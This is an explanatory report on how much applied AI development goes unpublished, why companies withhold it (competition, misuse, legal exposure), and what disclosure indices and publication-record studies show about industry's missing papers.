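# Unpublished AI development: how much applied work never appears in academic papers, and what that does to forecasts and evaluations

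## What counts as unpublished AI work?

A lot of the work that makes AI systems better never appears in a paper, even though the field has a large public literature. Researchers post papers online, often on the server arXiv, and some of the ideas behind today's chatbots first appeared that way. The transformer, the network design that most large language models use, was introduced in a 2017 paper. But an engineer may improve a system by finding a filter that takes junk out of the training data, a team may try forty settings and keep one, or a hobbyist may post a faster version of some code on a forum, all without writing a paper.

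Applied capability work is any work that makes an AI system do more, or do it better or more cheaply, in actual use. It includes engineering, data preparation and tuning as well as research. Such work is unpublished if it appears in no peer-reviewed paper or preprint (a paper posted before or without peer review), even if people can find it elsewhere. Nobody has measured how much unpublished work there is, partly because companies keep things to themselves and partly because "how much" is ambiguous.

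### How a company builds an AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, divides development into six stages. Developers first collect data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

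In post-training, developers adapt the model by training it further on chosen examples or rewarding it for good outputs, such as answers that human raters preferred or maths solutions that checked out. They then integrate the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, filters and web access. Some of the added software, called the harness or scaffolding, manages the model's tools, its memory and its attempts at a task. The last two stages are deployment, which can be public or limited to the company's own staff (internal deployment), and then a long run of updates.

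Experiments have no stage of their own in this scheme, though they take up a good deal of a developer's effort. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds openly available models, gives an unusually frank account of them in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how its team made a small language model called SmolLM3. The team ran over 100 ablations, which are short trial trainings that change one thing at a time, and kept a change only if the trial showed that it helped. Together with debugging, these trials used more than half as much computing as the final training run for the released model. The team needed them because intuition was a poor guide. For example, training on scientific papers from arXiv can make a small model worse, even though the papers look like excellent training material. The trials still didn't catch every problem, and the team had to restart the final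 run after about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) because of an unexpected problem with scale.

Little of this is normally published. Papers tend to cover the parts that other people can use in their own systems, such as a new training method, a dataset or a benchmark. The playbook describes the rest of the process as "full of decisions that don't make it into the final paper". Tunstall, one of its co-authors, goes further in a lecture abstract, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the paper. Both statements are impressions from people who train models at a company that is more open than most, and neither is based on a count.

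*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) comes closest to a stage-by-stage count of unpublished work. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each specified fact a company had disclosed about its flagship model or practices. Any public disclosure counted, so companies could score higher than they would in a search limited to papers. Even so, they averaged only 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, and eight of the 13 earned none. They averaged 26% on computing. Roughly half described their training stages and the purpose of each.

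Companies disclose more about tests of the finished model. Twelve of the 13 published results on capabilities, although only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. The public therefore learns a fair amount about how a model scores but rather little about how the company achieved those scores. This gap matters if Hugging Face is right that data curation influences the result more than any other part of training, because Wan and colleagues found the least disclosure about data.

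### The forms that disclosure can take

A company can make its work known in many ways without writing a paper, and these ways differ in what they let other people do with it.

| Form | Can others learn that the work exists? | Can they use it? | Can they check it? | Can they reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Yes | The idea, yes; the system only if code or weights come with it | Referees have; readers can if data and code are public | Sometimes |
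| Preprint | Yes | As with a paper | Readers can, but no referee has | Sometimes |
| Technical report (a company's own account of a model) | Yes | Seldom from the report alone | A little | Seldom |
| System card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) | Yes | No | Some tests, given access to the model | No |
| Patent | Yes, after a delay | With the owner's permission | In part | In part; settings and data are usually missing |
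| Code | Yes | Yes, within the licence | Yes | The software, yes; a model also needs data and computing |
| Weights | Yes | Yes, within the licence | The model's behaviour, yes; its training, no | No |
| Blog or forum post | Yes, if they come across it | Often | By trying it | Anything from not at all to completely |
| Product with no explanation | The product, yes; the methods, no | On the company's terms | Outward behaviour only | No |
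| Nothing at all | No | No | No | No |

The distinction between the first two rows affects how much industry work counts as published. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) tracked roughly 9,000 AI papers with public code, most of which began as preprints. Full publication followed for 23.2% of papers by purely academic teams and 4.7% of those by purely industrial teams. Both figures may be too low, because the study looked mainly for journal publications and AI researchers often publish at conferences, but the gap is wide. Preprints count as published here because counting only peer-reviewed work would make it seem that industry writes almost nothing.

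Companies post some technical reports as preprints, and these reports can contain almost nothing about method. A database of papers would still record such a report as a publication, with no record of what it omitted. Wan and colleagues found that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture. Yet many of the companies in the index publish a technical report or a model card (a short data sheet about a model).

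Conversely, downloadable weights can make a model's development seem more public than it is. Five of the 13 companies let anyone download the weights of their flagship model, and people sometimes call such models "open". Only IBM also released code that a third party could use to train the model. Outsiders can run, modify and probe the other four models but cannot recreate them.

Of the categories in the table, blog posts are the least predictable in how much they disclose. Most contain little detail, but Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, a post on the company's website, sets out the model's architecture, data mixture and training configuration, which is more than many formal papers contain. By contrast, Midjourney, which sells a popular image generator, earned none of the 34 points for disclosing how it built its model and was the only one of the 13 companies with no published capability tests.

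Companies also have to disclose some information to comply with the law or to sell shares. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of a general-purpose model's training data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, lists this summary among its documentation items. A company that wants to sell shares has to describe itself to investors, as Anthropic did in the filing that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *AI #192* (2026).

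### Unpublished, undisclosed and unreleased

People use these three words loosely, and a good deal of confusion follows.

The SmolLM3 playbook is unpublished in the sense used here because it came out as a long web document instead of a paper. A literature search can miss such work even though anyone can read it online. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a survey of the companies' research on making AI safe, included only papers. It described leaving out both unpublished research and research that companies had shared in another form as a potentially significant limitation.

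Undisclosed work is not public in any form. For example, anyone could pay to use o3, OpenAI's flagship model in the 2025 index, but OpenAI did not disclose how much computing it used to train the model. Ten of the other companies did not disclose this for their models either.

An unreleased model is one that people outside the company cannot use, though they may still know a great deal about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experimental OpenAI model that in 2025 solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. Nobody outside OpenAI could try the model at the time. Google likewise announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 with a leading benchmark score but, Mowshowitz complained, no way to use it.

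Work can move quickly from one category to another. In the spring of 2026, a leak revealed that Anthropic had a large new model called Mythos, which the company believed to be a step change in hacking ability. The complete source code of Claude Code, the harness that Anthropic sells to programmers, leaked in the same week (Mowshowitz, *AI #162*, 2026). By the end of April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and was giving it to a small group of organisations so they could prepare their defences (A News, *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful*, 2026). Within weeks, Mythos had gone from undisclosed to disclosed but closed to the general public. Without the leak, an outsider counting Anthropic's models in March would have missed Mythos and had no way of knowing it.

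### Who does the work

Three groups do most of it, and the evidence about them is very uneven.

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models and get nearly all the scrutiny. They also seem to disclose less as their models grow. Wan and colleagues observe that developers reveal the least about computing for the models that outsiders estimate use the most. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reached a similar conclusion about the most advanced models, according to A News, which cited the news site Axios rather than the Index itself.

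Ordinary firms also build AI for their own use, such as a bank's fraud detector or a factory's inspection system. Most can adapt an existing model. Hugging Face gives three reasons why some train their own: a specialised vocabulary or data structure that general models handle badly, hardware limits (for example, if the model has to run on a drone), and regulators who want to know exactly what went into the model. The result is an internal tool that the firm seldom has a reason to write about. The transparency index does not cover such firms. They probably leave the least public evidence of the three groups, and the amount of AI work they do is hard to estimate even roughly.

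Open-source developers release their code or weights for others to use. Some are companies, and others are loose groups of volunteers and academics. Dozens of contributors spent a year building the BLOOM model, a project Hugging Face started partly because it worried that a few industry laboratories would keep the knowledge to themselves. Much of this group's work is public but doesn't appear in academic papers. The group also overlaps with the first, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release the weights of very capable models. Those three averaged about 30 points out of 100 in the index, compared with 41 for all the companies, so releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else.

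### Why the unpublished share has no single value

Suppose one could see everything. What share of the work would be unpublished? It still depends on what one counts.

Suppose a hypothetical firm runs 1,000 experiments in a year, ships three products and publishes two papers. The unpublished share of its work depends on the unit of measurement. The papers report 40 of the experiments, so 96% of the experiments are unpublished. If each paper came from a separate research project and each product was also a project, three of the firm's five projects, or 60%, are unpublished. If ten of its 100 technical staff appear as authors, the unpublished share is 90% by headcount. If the research behind the papers cost $4 million out of a $50 million budget, the share is 92% by spending. Published experiments are often small, and if these used 1% of the firm's computing, the share is 99% by computing.

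Useful ideas are harder to count because some matter more than others. Suppose each of the 1,000 experiments tests one possible change, and 20 of those changes end up in the products. If the papers describe five of the 20, then 75% of the useful changes are unpublished. But if one of the five published changes produced half of the total improvement, and the other 19 split the remaining half evenly, the 15 unpublished changes account for only about 39% of the improvement. The same firm's work in the same year can correctly be called 39% or 99% unpublished, depending on what is counted.

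The 980 changes that the firm dropped contribute nothing by that last measure, but a competitor who had the list could skip 980 experiments. If a second firm discovers the same big idea and keeps quiet about it, that firm's work is unpublished even though the idea is in the literature. Adding up the hidden work of many companies therefore overstates how much knowledge the public lacks, by an amount that depends on how often the companies repeat each other's discoveries.

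Real cases are just as hard to classify. Hugging Face drew on more than 4,000 experiments for a free web manual on training models across many chips, according to The Decoder's article *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. A count of papers would miss this work, even though its main lessons are available to everybody. Spending is also hard to compare between companies. IBM reported that one of its models cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, while Writer, which makes AI for businesses, divided its $7–8 million into computing and research and gave no separate figure for data. Wan and colleagues could find no other company in the index that gave a total.

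Someone forecasting AI progress would presumably want to know what share of useful ideas goes unpublished, weighted by how much each idea helps. This is the hardest measure for an outsider to obtain. Publication databases list papers and authors, and company accounts, where they exist, list dollars and chips. Estimating useful ideas from any of these figures requires a guess about how much a typical experiment, or a typical million dollars, contributes.

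## Why does so much applied AI work go unpublished?

Publishing a paper can help a company recruit good people, but it also shows rivals how to catch up. Much of companies' unpublished work stays private because of this trade-off. A good deal more goes unpublished for duller reasons, such as engineers having no incentive to write it up.

### What a company gains and loses by publishing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists several reasons a company might give its ideas away. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers and conference talks build their reputations. This probably matters most to the most talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their skill. Open research also keeps a company's staff skilled enough to use what others discover, an ability economists call absorptive capacity.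 A company can also profit from giving away an idea if it owns something the idea makes more valuable, as when a software firm gives away a program and sells support for it.

AI companies have used the last of these strategies too. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), openness brought customers to Google's AI servers, and Meta hoped its free software would become an industry standard, making it easier to build new ideas into Meta's own products. In medicine, a paper can help sell the product. *20+ YC startups have recently published machine learning research*, a blog post by the heart-health software company Empirical Health, found at least 20 young startups with papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Six of them worked in biology or health, where peer-reviewed validation matters more.

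The main cost of publishing is the company's lead. Rivals who read the paper save the time and money they would have spent finding the method themselves. Publishing doesn't wipe out the whole lead, since, as Bostrom points out, copying an idea also takes time and effort. The cost therefore depends on the difference between two delays:

cost of publishing = value of a month's lead × (months for rivals to find the method themselves − months to copy it from the paper)

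Suppose each month of a company's lead is worth $5 million, and rivals would need eight months to discover its method but only two to copy it from a paper. Publishing shortens the lead by six months and costs the company $30 million. If publishing also brings recruits and reputation worth $10 million, the company should keep the method secret. But if rivals are only three months from making the same discovery, publishing costs $5 million and the company should publish. Real companies don't have such exact numbers, and leaks or departing staff can end a lead early, but the comparison explains a lot of what they do.

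A better way of cleaning training data can improve a rival's next model almost at once, so the company that develops it has a strong reason to withhold it. A test for dangerous behaviour gives a rival much less of an advantage. A company also loses little by releasing older or smaller models, and some large firms release the weights of only those. Anthropic described a similar policy to the news site Semafor in early 2024, saying that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*).

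The comparison also suggests why companies have become more secretive. A month's lead is worth more when there is more money to win, and Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion in late 2024 to $30 billion by April 2026, according to A News, citing Axios. The benefits of publishing a paper have presumably not grown as much.

Companies can earn this money without publishing, because customers can pay for a model without learning how it works. They can even earn it without selling their best model. Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a company keeping its most advanced system for itself while selling a restricted version or a distilled one (a model trained on another model's outputs).

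### Why patents and peer review don't help much

Patents exist to resolve this conflict. An inventor who discloses a method gets the right, for a limited time, to stop others from using it or to charge them for it. This works well in the pharmaceutical industry. But AI companies have learned that they often gain little by disclosing technical advances, according to Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, in a *Science* article that the blog (Roughly) Daily excerpted.

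Patents protect AI training methods less well than drugs, partly because copying is harder to detect. A chemist can buy a rival's drug and analyse it, but a rival's training method runs inside its own data centre. Customers see only the finished model's answers, which many different methods could have produced. A patent holder would therefore struggle to prove that a rival had used its method, even though the rival could have learned the method from the patent.

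The same article gives Google's transformer as a cautionary example. Google patented parts of the design, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist, says "I don't think anybody's paying Google for that". Detection can't be the obstacle here, because many companies openly say that they use transformers, but the example still shows that a patent on a very important AI method needn't bring in any money.

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, which weakens secrecy. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has tried to slow this with noncompete agreements. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that the company barred some senior researchers from working elsewhere for a year after they left, while paying them in full.

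Peer review can also take months or even years, by which time a company may have replaced the product that the paper describes. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, says many companies have turned to the "blogification" of research, announcing models and releasing code through blog posts and technical reports. Slow review explains why this work is missing from journals but not why it has no preprint, since preprints don't go through peer review.

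### How the large companies became more secretive

Google researchers published the transformer in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Anyone could use the idea, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Such openness was normal at the time. Bostrom noted in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted preprints, but that many companies doing more applied AI work were secretive.

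Albergotti writes that for about a decade, technology companies lured academics with large salaries and a promise that they could keep publishing. Even then, companies published when it served their interests. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) notes that firms in general were cutting back on public research while their presence at AI conferences grew, and concludes that the AI firms were acting strategically.

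The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the top AI companies less willing to publish their research. By early 2024 they were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers altogether. Albergotti reported that the head of one major AI company "looked at me like I was crazy" when asked whether the company would publish its discoveries.

OpenAI made the change explicit in March 2023 with its technical report on GPT-4. The report described the model's test results at length but gave no details of its architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Three years earlier, its paper on GPT-3 had stated the model's size and described its training data.

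Google DeepMind restricted publication more gradually. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field.

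An embargo makes commercial sense when it lets a company publish without giving up any of its lead. In the example above, rivals would find the method themselves within eight months. If the company delays its paper by six months, they need another two to copy the method, so the paper doesn't help them catch up sooner. If rivals would need two years to find an idea, six months is too short, and the company would do better to publish nothing.

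However, some of the reported restrictions had little to do with protecting a technical lead. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the company also held back comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, it also held back research that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If these reports are accurate, the restrictions both shrink the published record and skew it towards results that cause no trouble.

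All these accounts rely on the same report, which was based on unnamed staff. It is partly supported by a separate first-hand account from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who left DeepMind a month before the report appeared. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". His complaint was about research on security flaws, and he chose not to describe the specific disputes.

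### Did the new rules cost DeepMind its researchers?

If openness helps a company recruit, secrecy should make hiring harder. In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information, suggested that this had happened at DeepMind. According to Zeki's figures, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Its share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% by 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers said the rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal.

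The timing doesn't settle the matter. These figures cover only two dates more than three years apart, one before the embargo report and one after it, so they don't show whether the fall sped up after the rules changed. If Carlini is right that approval had been getting harder for years, the rules also have no clear starting date. Noncompete agreements further obscure the timing, because a researcher who quit over the rules in 2025 might not have joined a rival until 2026.

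Much else changed in those three years. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' cash offers, the chance of valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and low morale. Others disliked the move from open-ended science to product work. That move is hard to separate from the publication rules because both followed from Google's push to catch up. A former research scientist told Sifted, a news site about European startups, that he had left partly because he doubted his project would survive this push.

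Where the leavers went also suggests that freedom to publish was not their main reason for leaving. A quarter of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither company publishes much about how it builds its best models. Anthropic was hiring 22 people for each one who left. Freedom to publish may still matter a lot to some researchers, especially those in safety. Carlini went to Anthropic partly because he expected he could publish there.

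A better test would compare researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with colleagues whose papers did not. In Zeki's data, specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers but 15.6% of its joiners, while the company gained strength in robotics and in machine learning for science. The embargo, which covered generative AI, could explain this pattern, but so could rivals paying the most for people who can build language models.

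### What the companies publish now

Carlini described Anthropic's approach to publishing in 2025, based on more than 20 hours of conversations with its staff. As he understood it, Anthropic regards training the best models and designing products as important work that "isn't research, and so it's not published". It treats safety as research and publishes it because it doesn't think safety should be a competitive advantage. He was about to join the company and admitted he had received some special treatment, so other employees may have less freedom.

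By 2026 the question of what to publish extended from companies' own papers to outside reports about them. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised that outside evaluators, some of whom would work inside the companies, could publish their findings freely. But two people told Reuters that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what the evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

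Meta was the exception among big American companies in early 2024, when it made its research public and let almost anyone use its Llama models. Chinese companies have since become the most prominent examples of openness. *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026), an Italian news article about a study of highly valued AI companies, says that Chinese firms publish more steadily than American ones and that Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. This difference may be partly because a company that is trying to catch up has less of a lead to protect and more to gain from winning users.

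### Reasons other than competition

Some work goes unpublished because it could help criminals or hostile states. In February 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of "concerns about malicious applications", as *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) recounts. This reason was unusual at the time. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had observed that when AI researchers withheld results, they usually did so to protect intellectual property. It suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication and sharing certain hacking-related work only among trusted organisations.

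The risk of publishing depends on the subject. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that research into how models work internally is relatively safe to publish, while some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to defeat the defences. Carlini, by contrast, thinks security research should be open by default, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems secure and researchers need to learn from each other.

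Concern about misuse has since grown as models have become more capable. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Axios cited more than two dozen sources in a November 2026 report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and others whether to train them at all. A company that never releases a model has even less reason to describe how it made it, although withholding a model is different from withholding the method behind it.

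Outsiders have trouble judging how much of this secrecy is about safety, because companies usually have a commercial reason to withhold the same information. OpenAI, for example, gave both reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. One clue is whether a company shares the sensitive material with people it trusts, as the 2018 proposal recommended, since a company worried only about misuse would have little reason to refuse.

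**Legal exposure.** A copyright holder can use a detailed list of training data as evidence in a lawsuit, so companies have a reason to be vague about data even when the details wouldn't help a rival. This may contribute to the low scores for data in the transparency index, but good data is also a commercial advantage, and the scores don't show how much each motive contributes.

**State secrecy.** Military and intelligence agencies classify some of their work, and a classified project may leave no public trace. Governments can also restrict commercial models. Sherwood News reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, and the company responded by switching the models off for everyone. Officials cited national security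 but gave few specifics. The order restricted access, not publication, but it shows how quickly a government can close off a commercial system.

Most trial changes to a model don't help, and these failures often go unpublished because they are hard to write up. The idea might have worked with a larger model, different data or better settings, and ruling these out can take more experiments than the team wants to run.

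Much of the work that improves a product is routine engineering that carefully applies old ideas, while conferences look for new ones. Carlini mentions colleagues whose job is to build what researchers already know to be good practice into the product. Making a model 2% cheaper to run by fixing its memory use is valuable, but a referee probably wouldn't call it a discovery.

**Developers outside academia often gain little from writing papers.** Academics need papers to get jobs, but a bank's engineer is usually paid for a working system, and a paper would take weeks and require approval from managers and lawyers. Volunteers who write open-source software want to show their skill, and Bostrom cites evidence that doing so can raise their market value. Their code already shows that skill, so a paper adds little.

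The last three causes don't depend on secrecy. Even if companies dropped every restriction on publishing, most failed experiments and small fixes would probably stay unpublished.

### The dispute over openness

Bostrom argues that whether companies should publish more depends on the time scale and on what they would publish. In the short run, he argues, openness spreads useful techniques at almost no cost. The medium-run effect is less clear. Requiring every company to be open could discourage investment, because companies would earn less from their ideas, but it would also stop them from duplicating each other's research. He is more confident that progress would speed up if a single developer chose to be more open about basic research.

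Bostrom's main worry is about the long run. If everyone has the same algorithms, the race to build very advanced AI becomes closer, and the leader can't be careful without risking its lead. Suppose a developer needs six extra months to build and test a way of controlling its system. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, it will lose first place to a developer that may be less careful. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. Bostrom therefore thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good, but he is more doubtful about openness on source code, science and possibly capabilities.

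The argument holds only if the leader uses its lead for safety. If the leader would continue at full speed anyway, secrecy gives it more power without giving anyone more time. Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Many people shared this fear of concentrated power when the debate began, as Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI*, and it divided even AI safety researchers.

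Other defenders of openness focus more on scientific progress. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI for scientists, told The Next Web that DeepMind's restrictions would slow innovation. She doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. Her company has an interest in free research, but history gives her some support, since OpenAI built its business on a paper that Google published. That also explains why Google might not want to publish such research again.

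John Ioannidis, the Stanford researcher behind the study Grasso describes, makes a different case for publishing. He asks how anyone can tell whether a company's claims are true and reproducible without a scientific record. His team still accepts that protecting proprietary technology is a legitimate business choice, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*.

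People often confuse this dispute with a related one about downloadable models. Albergotti quotes David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, who warns that sophisticated attackers can download such models and disable their safety features. This is a strong objection to releasing weights, but it has little bearing on a paper that describes a better way to filter data. On the other side, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers the benefits of open-source AI overwhelming and the dangers of proprietary systems greater than those of misuse. LeCun has since started a company, AMI Labs, which ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) names as a leading example of secrecy in its field. That article is weak evidence, since it only briefly summarises a TechCrunch report.

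## What do publication records show about industry's missing papers?

Researchers can't count papers that don't exist, so they estimate indirectly how many are missing. Some check whether companies publish fewer papers than expected. Others track people who move from universities to companies and measure how much less they publish afterwards.

### How little AI start-ups publish

John Ioannidis of Stanford co-authored *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a bioRxiv preprint posted on 16 July 2026 that counts papers by AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. More than half of these companies had never played a leading role in a paper or preprint, according to the *Science* article that Roughly Daily excerpts. Together, the unicorns accounted for about one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025.

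According to news coverage, the 317 companies in the sample produced 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. Even if no work appears in both totals, that is only about 6.6 per company. Output also varies widely between companies. If more than half of them have no papers or preprints, the others must average at least 13 on the same assumption.

Health companies of similar value seem to publish more. An earlier study led by Ioannidis included 18 unicorns in fields such as digital health and personal genomics. MedCity News reported that they had published 425 papers, or about 24 each. Only 34 of the papers were highly cited. The comparison is rough because the study searched a medical database and may have counted authors differently.

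The AI study counted a company as playing a leading role if it supplied the first or last author. The first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it, so this rule avoids crediting a company for a university's project. But it also gives no credit to a company whose engineers built half of the system and are listed in the middle. The number of companies with no part in any paper is therefore no higher than the headline figure, and may be lower.

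The study also leaves out blog posts and technical reports that companies publish on their own websites. It would not count a document like Hugging Face's SmolLM3 playbook, although readers can learn more about training a model from it than from most papers. The study is therefore a reasonable measure of how much work doesn't appear in papers, but a poor measure of secrecy. A company with no papers might be keeping its research secret, describing it on a blog, or building an app on another company's model, with little research to report.

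The one-in-1,000 figure excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have published a great deal, because listed companies aren't unicorns. It therefore isn't industry's share of AI papers, which is several hundred times higher, as the conference studies below show. The list of unicorns may also be incomplete. More than a year before the preprint's count, Fortune's *There are 372 AI unicorns right now, according to PitchBook* (2025) gave a total 55 higher. Some of those companies may since have been sold or listed, and the two counts may use different definitions of an AI company.

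It is also hard to say how low one in 1,000 is without knowing how many researchers the unicorns employ. They would be publishing at the average rate if they employed one in every 1,000 of the world's AI researchers, but at a tenth of that rate if they employed one in 100.

### What happens when academics move to companies

Employment records show where researchers work even after they stop publishing. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked academic publication records to confidential US Census data on jobs and earnings. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published more in AI or a closely related subject than in any other field. They followed 42,000 such researchers from 2001 to 2021.

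Between 2001 and 2019, the share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% to 68%, while industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. As a rough estimate from these shares, academics produced about two and a half times as many papers per person as industry researchers in 2001, and about four and a half times as many in 2019.

Some of that gap comes from people who stopped doing research rather than from companies withholding it. A student who writes one AI paper and then becomes a sales manager is still an "AI researcher" in these data. Akcigit and colleagues therefore also examined how people's output changed when they left a university for a company.

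They compared the leavers with academics who moved from one university job to another, matched by field, age and year, because people who change jobs may differ from people who don't. They excluded the year just before the move, when job-hunting might distort a person's work, and used the year before that as the baseline. They included only leavers who stayed in industry for at least four years, which leaves out people who soon returned to a university.

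Three years after the move, the people who had gone to industry were writing 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and obtaining 530% more patents. The percentages come from a statistical model that estimates changes on a logarithmic scale:

percentage change = (e^β − 1) × 100

The estimates imply a fall of about 65% for papers (β = −1.04) and a rise of about 530% for patents (β = 1.84).

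The percentage increase in patents is large because these researchers had so few before moving. They averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, or one patent every 17 years. Applying the percentages to those averages gives about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents a year after the move. The average researcher therefore published about 1.4 fewer papers a year and gained about a third of a patent, so patents replaced only a small part of the lost papers, at least by number.

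The estimate for patents is also much less certain. Its standard error implies an increase of between about 120% and 1,700% (the 95% range), compared with a fall of 57% to 71% for papers. It is safe to say that leavers patent more, but the 530% estimate is too imprecise to carry much weight.

The fall in papers was gradual, reaching 25% in the year of the move, 49% a year later, 59% after two years and 65% after three. This is probably partly because people were still finishing and publishing work they began at the university. The decline had slowed by the third year but hadn't clearly stopped, so the long-run loss could be larger than 65%.

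There are two reasons for caution. First, the two groups clearly differed before the move. Academics who changed universities had been writing 3.39 papers a year, compared with 2.09 for those who left for industry, although Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the groups' output was already diverging, as their method requires. Second, some people may leave academia because they are tired of writing papers. They would have written less wherever they worked, but the whole drop would appear in the comparison as an effect of joining a company.

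The study covers people who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018, before the top companies became so secretive, and their output still fell by about two-thirds. The recent secrecy therefore can't fully explain industry's missing papers, though people who moved after 2022 may have cut back further.

### The estimate of 3,000 missing papers a year

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimate the total. They collected the papers of about 150,000 people who had published at one or more of 89 computer science conferences, and matched them to the job histories those people had posted on a professional networking site. They focused mainly on six "top firms": Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft.

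These firms have taken a growing share of new researchers. Among people who finished a PhD in 2005, about 5% worked at one of the six firms three years later and 26% had tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were about 11% and 15%.

Miserocchi and colleagues examined whether the firms were seeking out people who publish, since the public would lose few papers if a company hired people with no interest in research. They studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) between 2017 and 2020. ICLR is a leading AI conference that publishes its referees' reports, including those on papers it rejects.

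Accepted authors had written better papers than rejected ones and were more likely to have worked at a top firm already, so comparing all of them would be misleading. But many decisions are close. ICLR referees score papers from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning "marginally accept", and the conference accepts some papers with middling scores and rejects others. Chance plays a large part at such conferences. In 2014 NeurIPS, another leading conference, had a sample of its papers reviewed twice, and the second review rejected about 60% of the papers the first had accepted.

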